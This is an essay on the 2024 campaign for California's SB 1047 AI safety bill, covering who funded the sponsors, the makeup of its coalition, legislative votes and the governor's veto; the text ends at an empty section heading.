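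The Center's other large donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists $1,433,000 in February 2023, mainly for a philosophy fellowship and competition prizes. In April Open Philanthropy recommended another $4,025,729 in general support, according to Good Ventures. In October, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, it recommended a final $1,866,559, which Open Philanthropy (2023) called an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. So Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding the Center before the bill was introduced, but its money still helped cover the Center's costs for most or all of the campaign.

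Together, the Center and the Action Fund received about $7.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and $6.6 million from Tallinn between late 2023 and the end of 2024. The effective altruism charge is accurate about where the Center's money came from.

Tallinn also funded people who explained the bill or answered questions about it. In 2024 he gave $204,000 to METR, whose policy director answered legislators' technical questions, and $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Nathan Calvin that August. He also made an unconditional gift of $200,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long guide to the bill. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz and Alexander among the twelve people who advised Tallinn on grants in the second half of that year.

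But taking Tallinn's money did not make an organization part of the AI safety community. In 2024 he also gave $1 million to the foundation behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and $75,000 to ACM FAccT, a conference for researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing.

The money also does not show that the Center's staff were insincere. Open Philanthropy described the Center's purpose as reducing existential risks from AI, and a donor with that goal will naturally look for people who already share it. There is some evidence that Dan Hendrycks put his views ahead of his finances. Alexander reported that Hendrycks said he had turned down $20 million of equity in Elon Musk's company xAI. That claim rests on Hendrycks's word, and Alexander had at first wrongly reported that Hendrycks had given the equity away.

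### Encode Justice: ally first, grantee later

Encode Justice's $50,000 was a small fraction of what the Action Fund received, and the way it was decided makes the group look even less like a favorite of the safety movement. Tallinn's advisers worked in three panels. The main panel of six, which included Alexander, recommended about $1.5 million for the Action Fund and nothing for Encode Justice. The fairness panel also recommended nothing for Encode Justice, although the group had started by working on algorithmic bias. The freedom panel recommended $21,000, and the other $29,000 came from a calculation that averaged the views of all twelve advisers.

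Encode Justice had been a sponsor since February 2024, and Tallinn's advisers met in the second half of that year, so the timing doesn't suggest that he bought the group's support. Encode Justice's main funder in 2023 was the Omidyar Network.

Encode's *Donate* page now lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. It also lists several not mainly concerned with AI catastrophes, including the Archewell Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and a fund for young people working on responsible technology. The page gives no amounts or dates, so it can't show which funders mattered most in 2024.

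The Future of Life Institute is the more important link. It worked with Encode Justice on a joint letter to Congress in October 2023 and sent someone to the June 2024 hearing to register support for SB 1047. It was also a funder, alongside Tallinn, in the late 2023 grant round. The institute later gave Encode $250,000 in general support. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) announced the grant on 1 February 2025, four months after the veto, though the institute may have decided on it earlier.

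The public alliance seems to have come before the money. Sneha Revanur's account that ChatGPT changed her mind is plausible, and if she was after safety money, she had to wait a long time for much of it. Still, the record doesn't rule out that Encode Justice, a small youth group in 2023, saw which causes had rich donors and changed its emphasis in the hope of a grant.

Staff links also grew closer after the campaign. Calvin still spoke for the Action Fund when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. By March 2025 he was at Encode, and in 2026 Revanur told 80,000 Hours that he was its general counsel. His move can't explain why Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 a year earlier, and people who spend months on the same campaign often end up working together. But Calvin and Revanur were colleagues when they gave their more recent accounts of the bill, so their agreement is weaker evidence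 than it would have been in 2024.

The lobbyist Lea-Ann Tratten's role is less clear. She told the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June 2024 that she represented the Action Fund, according to the CalMatters transcript. But Chabria's *Tech bros hate this college student*, a Los Angeles Times column from September 2025, reported that Encode had hired her "last year", while Revanur was backing SB 1047. Tratten may have worked for both sponsors at once, or started working for Encode Justice after the hearing. Chabria may also have simplified an arrangement that the sponsors shared.

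A shared lobbyist shows that two sponsors of the bill coordinated, as one would expect of co-sponsors, but it is weak evidence that they were one organization. Lobbying firms have many clients, and one firm that worked for the Action Fund also represented OpenAI.

Suspicion about Encode's backers continued after SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Musk, subpoenaed Encode. According to Chabria, OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group. OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation. Revanur said that Encode had no affiliation with Musk apart from filing a brief in his lawsuit, and called the claims "ridiculous and baseless". Encode's policy is to refuse money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, which would exclude Musk, though it accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. If Musk had a tie to one of the bill's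 sponsors, it was to the Center, because Hendrycks advised xAI.

In February 2024, Encode Justice was an independent group that had come to agree with the AI safety community about catastrophic risk. It had its own founder, history and main donor. Since then the distinction has mostly disappeared. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode looks for ways to "build power for the cause of AI safety", and its grant from Tallinn in 2025 was ten times the previous one. Tan's remark would describe Encode more fairly after the bill than when it signed on.

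### Economic Security California and the alleged deal

The critics' case is weakest for Economic Security California. Tallinn's funding was one of the links in the list that Tan was answering, but neither the group nor its parent appears among Tallinn's listed grants from late 2023 to 2026. Either could still have received money from another donor in the effective altruism movement.

The best evidence on the other side is Ari Kagan's June 2024 testimony for the group, which was about catastrophes rather than market power. Someone who heard only that testimony might well have placed him in the AI safety community. The testimony shows that the group was willing to make the safety case, and perhaps that Kagan believed it. But it is weak evidence about the whole organization, because the group's press releases had a different emphasis.

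Alexander, who considered Economic Security California an outsider to the safety movement, attributed its sponsorship to "some kind of deal" that combined its idea for CalCompute with the safety advocates' proposals. He relied on anonymous sources and was close to the safety side himself, so he is a good witness on who belonged to that movement but a less reliable one on its negotiations with an outside group.

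In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced CalCompute and the safety rules together in SB 294, his outline bill. The office said CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. It named only one organization that had been consulted on the bill, the Alignment Research Center, a safety group founded by Paul Christiano. It did not mention Economic Security Project.

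According to Calvin, Wiener approached the three sponsors to turn this outline into a full bill. If that is right, Wiener had already combined CalCompute with the safety rules before the sponsors joined, so nobody had to trade one for the other. Economic Security Project could have suggested the cluster to him before September 2023, since he said he had consulted many experts and did not list them all. But the outline makes it unlikely that CalCompute was added late by merging two wish lists.

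The group probably did influence what CalCompute became. In the outline, the cluster was for "research into the safe and secure development of large-scale AI systems" and was intended for AI researchers and smaller developers. By February 2024, Wiener was also promising access for community groups, in a statement that Economic Security California Action published. According to the notes to *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, an interview with Teri Olle on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she "had a hand in" this part of SB 1047. A contributing role fits the dates better than Alexander's claim that her organization came up with the idea.

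The pricing provisions are more likely to have come from bargaining. In September 2023, Wiener's office proposed identity checks on large cloud customers but did not mention these provisions. They were in SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it five months later. They served Economic Security California's aims and not the safety advocates', so that group most likely asked for them, though Wiener may have wanted them himself.

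The bill's wording doesn't settle the question. An early printed text of *SB 1047* has a single finding that the state should help avoid AI's "most severe risks" and also make computing power accessible to academics and startups. A drafter might combine those goals as part of a bargain between two groups, or because the senator had wanted both all along.

Economic Security California Action's press release from February 2024 fits Alexander's account somewhat better. The group named neither of the other sponsors and thanked Wiener for "spearheading this endeavor". After the veto, its parent organization, Economic Security Project, still treated CalCompute as separable from the rest of the bill. In January 2025 its president wrote in CalMatters (2025) that the proposal had been "hidden in the bill" and deserved continued attention, which is probably not how someone would describe part of an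 indivisible plan.

Alexander was probably right about a deal if he meant only that each group supported the whole text in return for the parts it cared about most, as happens with nearly every co-sponsored bill. If he meant that two separate proposals became one bill only after the sponsors bargained, SB 294 is strong evidence against him.

Economic Security California was therefore an outside ally with its own reasons, and it remained one in 2025. That year it co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode and a new partner, the Secure AI Project, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. Tallinn's 2025 grants included $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, but none for Economic Security Project.

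## Which organizations outside AI safety backed the bill

Several organizations outside the AI safety community joined Economic Security California in supporting SB 1047. By June 2024, they included a large labor union, a progressive campaign network and a Latino foundation. In September, the actors' union and a large group of entertainers asked the governor to sign the bill. But groups like these made up only a small part of the official lists of supporters in spring 2024, and no civil liberties group was listed as an unconditional supporter.

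When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, his office published a list of endorsements that included no unions, community organizations or civil liberties groups. Politicians usually launch a bill with the best endorsements they have, so Wiener probably had no endorsements from such groups yet.

### Counting the official supporters

Before a California legislative committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis that ends with a list of the organizations that have formally registered a position. The list of supporters gives a better picture of the breadth of support than a press release, because it includes every organization that wrote in, not just those a campaign chooses to publicize. It is still a crude measure, because a student club at Harvard and a union with hundreds of thousands of members each count once.

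Legislative staff produced a dozen analyses of SB 1047 between March and October 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The table compares the lists of supporters from the bill's first hearing in each house, held by the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April and the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June. It leaves out the three sponsors and groups each remaining organization by its main activity. "AI safety groups" focus mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, and include student clubs and one consulting firm, Gladstone AI. "Companies and investors" covers all other businesses, whether or not they work on AI. The table doesn't count groups as supporters if they would support the bill only if it changed.

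| Type of supporter | 2 April 2024 | 18 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 14 | 13 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 19 |
| Labor unions | 1 | 1 |
| Progressive and community groups | 1 | 2 |
| Civil liberties groups | 0 | 0 |
| Other research and education bodies | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

AI safety groups and businesses made up 34 of the 38 supporters in April and 32 of the 36 in June, or nearly 90 percent both times. By this measure, the coalition did not broaden between April and June.

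Some of these classifications are debatable. AE Studio, a software company, also does research on AI safety, and Elicit, which makes a research assistant, grew out of a nonprofit with similar concerns. Counting both as safety groups would raise the April figure from 14 to 16. A few very small businesses, such as Paper Farms and Denizen, are hard to classify. But moving names between the first two rows doesn't change the main result, which is that only four supporters fall outside those rows.

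Garry Tan's jibe about "EA just doing EA things" was partly accurate about the early list of supporters, though it ignored the exceptions. Many of the safety groups had little standing with California legislators. The list included student groups at Harvard and MIT, and the companies on it were mostly small, with no leading AI developer among them.

Staff summaries gave a different impression of the coalition than the lists of supporters did. The Senate committee's *SB 1047* said that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but its list included only one labor organization, the District Council of Iron Workers. The Assembly committee's *SB 1047* referred to "a variety of advocacy groups including the Future Society". The Future Society works on AI governance, so naming SEIU California, which had just joined, would have better shown the range of the bill's supporters.

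The number of names also overstates how many organizations made the case independently. Assembly staff quoted a joint letter from "labs, startups, and other entities", again including the Future Society, and many of the smaller supporters probably signed it. The signers wrote that SB 1047 built on executive orders from Newsom and Biden and on the companies' promises to the White House, and that it would keep California a leader in AI. Of the 36 supporters in June, 33 had also been on the April list, as one would expect if a campaign had collected most of its names at the start.

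Five names on the first list were missing from the second: the Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and Imbue, an AI company. The Future of Life Institute still supported the bill, and sent someone to the June hearing to say so, even though the analysis for that hearing didn't list it. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that develops rules for auditing AI systems, seems unlikely to have lost interest just as the committee was making outside audits compulsory. Some groups may not have sent the Assembly a new letter. There is no evidence to show whether the Iron Workers, a union, had changed their position.

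The list of opponents grew faster than the list of supporters. The Senate committee listed nine opponents in April, and the Assembly committee listed 21 in June, including two that would have dropped their opposition if the bill changed. All were business groups or companies. The new opponents included the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents firms that supply traffic barriers. None of these groups was likely to train a frontier model. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of trade associations, so the opponents' list, like the supporters', represented fewer independent judgments than names.

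No union, civil rights group or privacy group appeared among the opponents on either list. Later, a few organizations that were not trade associations joined the opposition. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted a coalition letter whose signers included the American Consumer Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics. The signers warned of a "chilling effect" on AI research and said the bill could slow progress in science and medicine. Both groups generally favor light regulation, so their opposition was no more surprising than a safety group's support.

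### Two unions, a campaign network and a foundation

Only a few of the names on the two lists were labor, progressive, or community groups, but they matter more than their number suggests. The April list included the Iron Workers and Indivisible CA StateStrong, part of a national network of progressive activists. The June list still included Indivisible and had three new names: the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU California), the Latino Community Foundation, and Chapman University, a private university in Orange County.

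SEIU was the most valuable of these backers. It represents health workers, janitors and public employees, among others, and is one of the most powerful unions in California politics. SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation still supported the bill in September, when it was on Newsom's desk. The Verge Today named both among the bill's "powerful supporters" that month.

Neither committee's analysis quoted a letter from any of these organizations, so their reasons are partly guesswork. SB 1047 contained things a union might like, including whistleblower protection, which Wiener had promised by the June hearing to expand. The plan for CalCompute also required the state to consider how the cluster would affect the state's ability to keep technology workers in public jobs, a natural concern for a union with many members in government.

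The final text did more for unions by adding labor organizations to the groups that would plan CalCompute. But that change came in August, about two months after SEIU backed the bill, so it cannot have been the union's original reason for supporting it. It could have been a response to SEIU's support, or part of a broader change that also added consumer advocates and ethicists.

The Latino Community Foundation may have backed the bill because it cared about who would benefit from AI. Wiener told the Assembly committee that CalCompute would let community groups help develop large AI systems and bring them closer to "the values and needs of California communities". That has more obvious appeal for a foundation that funds Latino organizations than a rule about testing for biological weapons. The foundation may also have thought the safety rules were sensible, as many people without a special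 interest in AI did.

There is little direct evidence of who recruited these supporters. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode Justice's work on the bill included winning over labor unions, so her group is the best-documented candidate for having recruited SEIU. But she did not describe how the union was persuaded, and Nathan Calvin said on the same podcast that the sponsors had not known beforehand that parts of their coalition would back the bill. This suggests that SEIU was not a long-standing ally that one sponsor could count on.

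Economic Security California seems most likely to have connected the campaign to Indivisible and the Latino Community Foundation, because it was the only sponsor whose main work was progressive economic policy. This is an inference from their politics, and none of the three has said so. Wiener may also have made the connection, since he had recruited the sponsors himself and a Democratic senator deals with unions and community groups on dozens of bills. It would therefore be unfair to credit the sponsors with every ally the bill gained just because they ran the campaign.

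### The actors' union and the entertainers' letter

The best-known supporters from outside AI safety, including SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and other performers, were the last to back the bill. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike in 2023 partly because of AI, and in 2024 it was also supporting two California bills that dealt directly with its members' fears. According to KQED, one would require permission to use a dead person's likeness, and the other would prohibit some uses of digital replicas. SB 1047 would have done neither. It would have allowed a model that could imitate an actor perfectly, as long as the model posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

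SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that, in its letter, the union sounded worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and willing to support almost any bill against AI, "no matter how distantly related". Alexander also supported the bill, which makes his unflattering description more believable than it would be from an opponent.

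Entertainers followed with a separate open letter in late September, after Newsom signed the two digital replica bills and a few days before he vetoed SB 1047. Many of the signatories belonged to SAG-AFTRA. According to The Verge Today, they said they were "genuinely grateful" for the new laws, but that SB 1047 was different because "it's about protecting everyone", not just artists. Alexander thought this letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk than the union's letter had.

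The timing helps the signatories' case, because they had already got the laws that protected their work and had no further professional gain to expect from SB 1047. But signing took little effort, and a public letter with famous names on it can attract people who have not thought much about the details. The letter is therefore better evidence of what the entertainers were willing to say together than of what each of them believed.

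The policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted that Encode Justice had recruited more than one hundred SAG-AFTRA members, presumably meaning the people behind the open letter. He said they knew little about catastrophic risk and supported SB 1047 because they disliked AI in general. He also said that some even dismissed the possibility of catastrophic risk, but he did not name them. Ball was warning the safety movement against alliances of this kind.

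His claim is plausible for some signatories, since any letter with a hundred names will include people with different reasons. But he may have confused doubt about rogue AI with doubt that AI could contribute to any disaster. As Calvin had pointed out, people did not have to believe in rogue AI to support the bill. An actor who found killer robots silly but worried about hackers would still have had good reason to sign. But the bill's safety rules covered only disasters, so someone who thought AI could not contribute to one would have had no such reason.

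At least some supporters in show business had thought about the subject for a long time. Alexander named Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom he called a long-time effective altruist. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive while on OpenAI's board in November 2023. These ties make him a poor example of support from outside the AI safety community, although most readers of the letter would have thought of him only as an actor. Alexander also mentioned Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet.

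There is fairly good evidence that Encode Justice recruited the entertainers, but not of which sponsor recruited the other new supporters. Ball credited Encode Justice, and he had no reason to flatter it. Revanur said that her group had worked to win over Hollywood actors, and one actor, Jason George, co-wrote her September article to Newsom. This evidence is about individual performers and does not show that Encode Justice also secured the union's endorsement, though the same contacts would have been useful for both.

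SAG-AFTRA's endorsement doesn't appear in the table because the union was on neither list. It made the bill's support noticeably broader than it had been in June. It came after both houses had voted, so only the governor was left to persuade.

### Groups concerned with present harms

Encode Justice began as a digital rights group, but the two other digital rights groups that had taken a position by June were more cautious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a national civil liberties group based in San Francisco, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, told the Assembly committee they would support SB 1047 if it was amended.

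Committee staff did not report which changes they wanted. The bill's identity checks on large cloud customers were an obvious problem for a privacy group. Cloud companies would have had to record these customers' IP addresses and login times and give the records to the state on request. Few customers buy enough computing power to train a covered model, so this would not have been mass surveillance, but civil liberties groups tend to object to such rules before they spread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has also long defended the freedom to publish software, and the bill's effect on open models was still in dispute.

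The summer's amendments eased some of the worries about open models, but the final bill kept the record-keeping rules. It is unclear whether the amendments satisfied either group, so neither can safely count as a supporter or an opponent of the bill Newsom vetoed.

TechEquity, which campaigns for the benefits of technology to reach everyone, was not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents, even though Assembly staff quoted its AI policy principles at some length. Those principles included putting the burden of proof on developers to show that their tools do no harm, and dealing with concentrated power. Both fit SB 1047 quite well, and the second resembles Economic Security California's own message. TechEquity's absence is puzzling, but it may have had no objection to the bill and merely considered other work more urgent.

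That other work may relate to TechEquity's first principle, which is that people should have a say over technology that affects their access to jobs, housing and health care. SB 1047 didn't address this, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 did that same year. It would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools and tell people before using one to make an important decision about them. This is close to what Revanur had wanted when she campaigned against bail algorithms in 2020. A group with one or two lobbyists and a particular concern about discrimination had good reason to work on Bauer-Kahan's bill instead of Wiener's. KQED reported that AB 2930 failed that session, as did AB 3211, which would have required AI makers to label generated content.

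Supporting one bill did not rule out supporting the other. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that strengthened SB 1047 in June, and she praised CalCompute. The absence of most AI ethics groups from the lists therefore suggests different priorities more than hostility to the bill.

Some people thought SB 1047 was a distraction. One critic told Fortune (Goldman, 2024) that the conversation should be about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars or scammers who "clone your mom's voice". Wiener told Zoe Lofgren that other bills dealt with many such problems, and that answer applies here too. The objection is stronger as a complaint about attention, because SB 1047 was by far the most famous of those bills and reporters writing about it were not writing about AB 2930.

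Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, had a different objection. He told Fortune that the aim of making AI developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions, but he thought the bill's drafters had misunderstood how people develop AI. Public bodies, charities and groups of researchers train large models, as do big companies that want to put them in products, and the bill would have put the same duties on all of them.

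That was a fair point, because the bill covered models based on their cost, regardless of who built them. But in 2024, few if any charities or research groups could spend more than $100 million on computing power for one model. A public project might reach that level later, and CalCompute was supposed to help outsiders do more ambitious work. Even then, it is hard to see why a university's model should escape testing if it could help someone attack a power grid. A more useful exception would have reduced paperwork for public projects but still required testing.

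Some left-wing writers received the bill more warmly than Alexander had expected. He quoted an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that called the dispute "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. He also admitted that its writer, Garrison Lovely, was an effective altruist. This makes the article weaker evidence of outside support, though the magazine's editors still chose to publish it.

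The socialist magazine *Current Affairs* published an article calling AI safety legislation a "no-brainer". Its editor, Nathan Robinson, said he used to think most claims about AI were hype, partly because they came from people who had exaggerated the promise of cryptocurrency, but he changed his mind after using the new systems and finding them very powerful. Revanur had changed her mind in much the same way after ChatGPT came out. Robinson's main fears were about weapons, engineered viruses and institutions "over which we have no control", so he shared both the Action Fund's concern about catastrophe and Economic Security California's concern about power.

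## Did the alliance sway legislators, the governor or the public?

The alliance did not persuade Newsom to sign SB 1047, which he vetoed. There is also little sign that it won votes in the legislature or made the bill more popular. Legislators supported the bill most heavily in the spring, before most of its known allies from outside AI safety had appeared. The first poll, in May, already found a large majority in favor.

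### The votes and the arrival of allies

Until July 2024 hardly anyone in the legislature voted against SB 1047. The bill's legislative history records unanimous approval by three Senate committees and the Assembly's privacy committee, and a single vote against it on the Senate floor. The opposing votes came later:

| Vote in 2024 | For–against | Allies from outside AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 2 April | 9–0 | Iron Workers and Indivisible on the official list |
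| Full Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | No others documented |
| Assembly privacy committee, 18 June | 8–0 | SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation now listed |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee, 2 July | 9–1 | No others documented |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee, 15 August | 11–3 | No others documented |
| Full Assembly, 28 August | 48–16 | No others documented |
| Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes, 29 August | 30–9 | No others documented |

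SEIU and the foundation first appear on the June list of supporters and may have joined shortly before the Senate's May vote. But when senators approved the bill in committee in April, its official supporters included only one union and one progressive network. The actors' union and the entertainers added their support in September, after legislators had finished voting on the bill.

The bill lost support among legislators while its coalition was growing, though the new allies probably didn't drive anyone away. Opponents were organizing over the same months and may have gained more support that summer than the sponsors did. An ally could also have kept a wavering member from defecting, which would not show up in a vote count.

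### Who voted which way

CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby and an opponent of the bill, published how each member voted. In May, 30 Democrats and two Republicans in the Senate voted for the bill. Shannon Grove, a Republican, cast the only vote against it, and most of the seven senators who did not vote were also Republicans.

The Assembly was more divided:

| Assembly, 28 August | For | Against | Not voting |
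|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly however many members take part, so not voting has much the same effect as voting no. LAist reported a first count of 41–9, the minimum needed to pass, and members added seven votes to each side later that day. The Senate's final vote of 30–9 is consistent with a party-line split, because CalChamber listed 31 Democrats and nine Republicans there. However, CalChamber published votes by name only for the May vote.

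The margins look less impressive beside those of other technology bills that CalChamber opposed that session:

| Bill | Subject | Senate | Assembly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | 32–1, then 30–9 | 48–16 | Vetoed |
| AB 2930 | Automated decision tools | No floor vote | 50–14 | Died in the Senate |
| AB 2481 | Young people on social media | 31–3 | 46–0, then 58–0 | Signed |
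| SB 1446 | Self-checkout and other store technology | 25–12 | No floor vote | Died in the Assembly |
| SB 1327 | Tax on digital advertising | 27–7 | No floor vote | Died in the Assembly |

The closest comparison is AB 2930, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AI bill on algorithmic discrimination. Business fought it too, yet it did slightly better in the Assembly than SB 1047 without the same alliance behind it. California's large Democratic majority often passes such bills by about three to one. SB 1047's 32–1 Senate vote is more unusual, but it came before the loudest part of the opposition campaign.

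Some members treated the two AI bills differently, but these differences roughly cancel out. Four of the seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 had voted for AB 2930. Four other Democrats who had held back from voting on AB 2930 supported SB 1047, as did Marie Waldron, a Republican who had opposed AB 2930.

Legislators' general attitudes to business regulation explain part of the result. Of the 62 Assembly Democrats, 20 sided with CalChamber on more than half of the votes it scored, excluding SB 1047. Twelve of those 20 (60 percent) voted for SB 1047, compared with 34 of the other 42 (81 percent). Democrats might divide in roughly the same way over any new rule for a large industry. The sponsors may have persuaded some members, but the split can be explained without assuming they did.

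### What legislators said

Wiener's case to fellow senators focused mainly on Congress. He said that it had failed for years to act on social media and data privacy despite bipartisan support, and that an executive order could be "revoked in a heartbeat", according to CalMatters. He thought California had to lead until Congress passed a strong law. All three sponsors could agree with that argument, but senators could also accept it without knowing who the sponsors were.

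Two other members gave reasons closer to Economic Security California's. Bauer-Kahan praised CalCompute in June because it would create competition, and she voted for the bill in August. Devon Mathis, the other Republican who supported it in the Assembly, wanted Big Tech to follow some kind of rule. These remarks are the best evidence that the alliance gave legislators reasons they liked. But Bauer-Kahan already had her own bill to regulate AI, and Mathis's distrust of Big Tech could have come from many other sources.

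Senator María Elena Durazo had asked about equity, and Wiener answered by citing CalCompute and the pricing provisions. She voted for the bill in May, as did nearly every other Democrat in the Senate. The June hearing did not persuade Jacqui Irwin and Joe Patterson, who both questioned Wiener there and voted no on the Assembly floor.

Wiener's position and willingness to compromise are simpler explanations than the alliance for much of the support. He chaired the Senate's budget committee, and CalChamber noted that legislators are sometimes unwilling to vote against a colleague. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. Those changes included dropping a proposed state office, which may have won more votes than any endorsement.

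After the Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund suggested another explanation. He said in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill and that it was "great to see lawmakers agree". Lawmakers' votes matched the majority view in the polls, but that doesn't mean the polls persuaded them, and the first poll was still under way when the Senate voted.

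### The House Democrats and Encode Justice's reply

Support for the bill from a union and progressive groups did not keep some prominent Democrats in Congress from criticizing it. Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener against the bill on 7 August. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, followed with a statement on 13 August, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites. CalChamber reported that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California also sent a critical letter in the same week as Lofgren's.

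Lofgren, Khanna and six other House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a separate statement.

The members of Congress argued that the science of testing AI was too young to support legal requirements. Kohler quoted Lofgren's objection to "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". The members also feared the bill would harm open models, warned that companies might leave California or withhold products there, and wanted lawmakers to deal with present problems such as deepfakes. Pelosi and the letter's signatories both relied on Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill. Astral Codex Ten complained that neither mentioned Li's AI startup, which was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. That connection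 was worth disclosing, but it does not make Li's argument wrong.

Encode Justice answered point by point. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the nine members of Congress that they were obstructing a state while Congress itself was making no progress. Gandhi added that if they wanted a federal law instead, they could write one that overrode California's.

Gandhi's strongest points corrected their claims about the bill's text. They had said that developers would have to follow testing guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not yet issued. Gandhi replied that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July anyway. He also reminded them that the bill limited the shutdown duty and a developer's responsibility for open models that others had fine-tuned.

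Like Calvin, he answered the worry about companies leaving by saying that a company could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters. This was a weaker answer to the worry about open models, since a company could stay and still release fewer of them. He agreed that SB 1047 didn't cover deepfakes and said other laws should.

Gandhi also noted that the signatories supported CalCompute, which was Economic Security California's part of the bill. That support did not lead them to accept the rest.

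He ended by arguing that the politicians were defying their own constituents, citing polling that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. He overstated what the pollster had asked, and a statewide figure is weak evidence of opinion in Pelosi's district or Khanna's. He asked the politicians to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. Pelosi apparently did not, since a mid-September poll still listed her among the bill's leading critics.

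Pelosi may have had other reasons for opposing the bill. KQED reported that Wiener was expected to run for her House seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Astral Codex Ten repeated a claim by unnamed insiders that Pelosi was running a "shadow campaign" against him. The rivalry was real, but it can't explain why the other eight opposed the bill, and Lofgren's objections were detailed and consistent.

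### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill one day before his deadline. His main stated reason was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote in his veto message, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation.

Critics had spent the summer demanding that the bill leave smaller developers alone, but the governor rejected it for doing so. Scott Alexander doubted that anyone considered this a flaw in the bill.

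Alexander went too far, because Newsom had identified a real gap in SB 1047. The bill would not have covered cheap, specialized models like the drug-discovery system that Encode Justice had cited in its 2023 letter to Congress. But a gap is normally a reason to amend a law or pass a second one, and it is hard to see how having no rules for large models made anyone safer from small ones.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's views "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes", according to Wiener's office. If that is accurate, Wiener and the sponsors negotiated for months with companies, committees and researchers without learning what Newsom wanted, even though he could veto the bill.

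Opponents began lobbying Newsom before the Assembly voted. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged him to veto the bill, calling it premature and a duplication of federal work. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a similar letter on the day of the Assembly vote, signed by groups including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Counting the House Democrats' letter, both business groups and members of his own party had asked Newsom for a veto before the bill reached his desk.

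Opponents also reportedly lobbied in private, though the fullest account here comes from the losing side. Relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, Alexander named the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents. Conway, who had helped organize technology executives against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to fight it, "apparently lobbied against the bill". A governor may well listen to someone like that, but Alexander offered no direct evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favor. Newsom could have found Pelosi's public objections persuasive, or at least convenient, without hearing from Conway.

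More than 100 organizations and companies had endorsed SB 1047 by mid-September, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But some endorsers cared about the bill more than others. Newsom had already signed the two digital replica bills that mattered more directly to SAG-AFTRA, so he could more easily disappoint the actors over SB 1047. For the companies that expected to fall under SB 1047, no other bill before him could make up for his signing it.

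In his veto message, Newsom accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and that California should act, and he set up an expert working group on frontier models. Pressure from the coalition may have encouraged him to soften the veto in this way, but he might equally have done so after hearing only from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### What the polls asked

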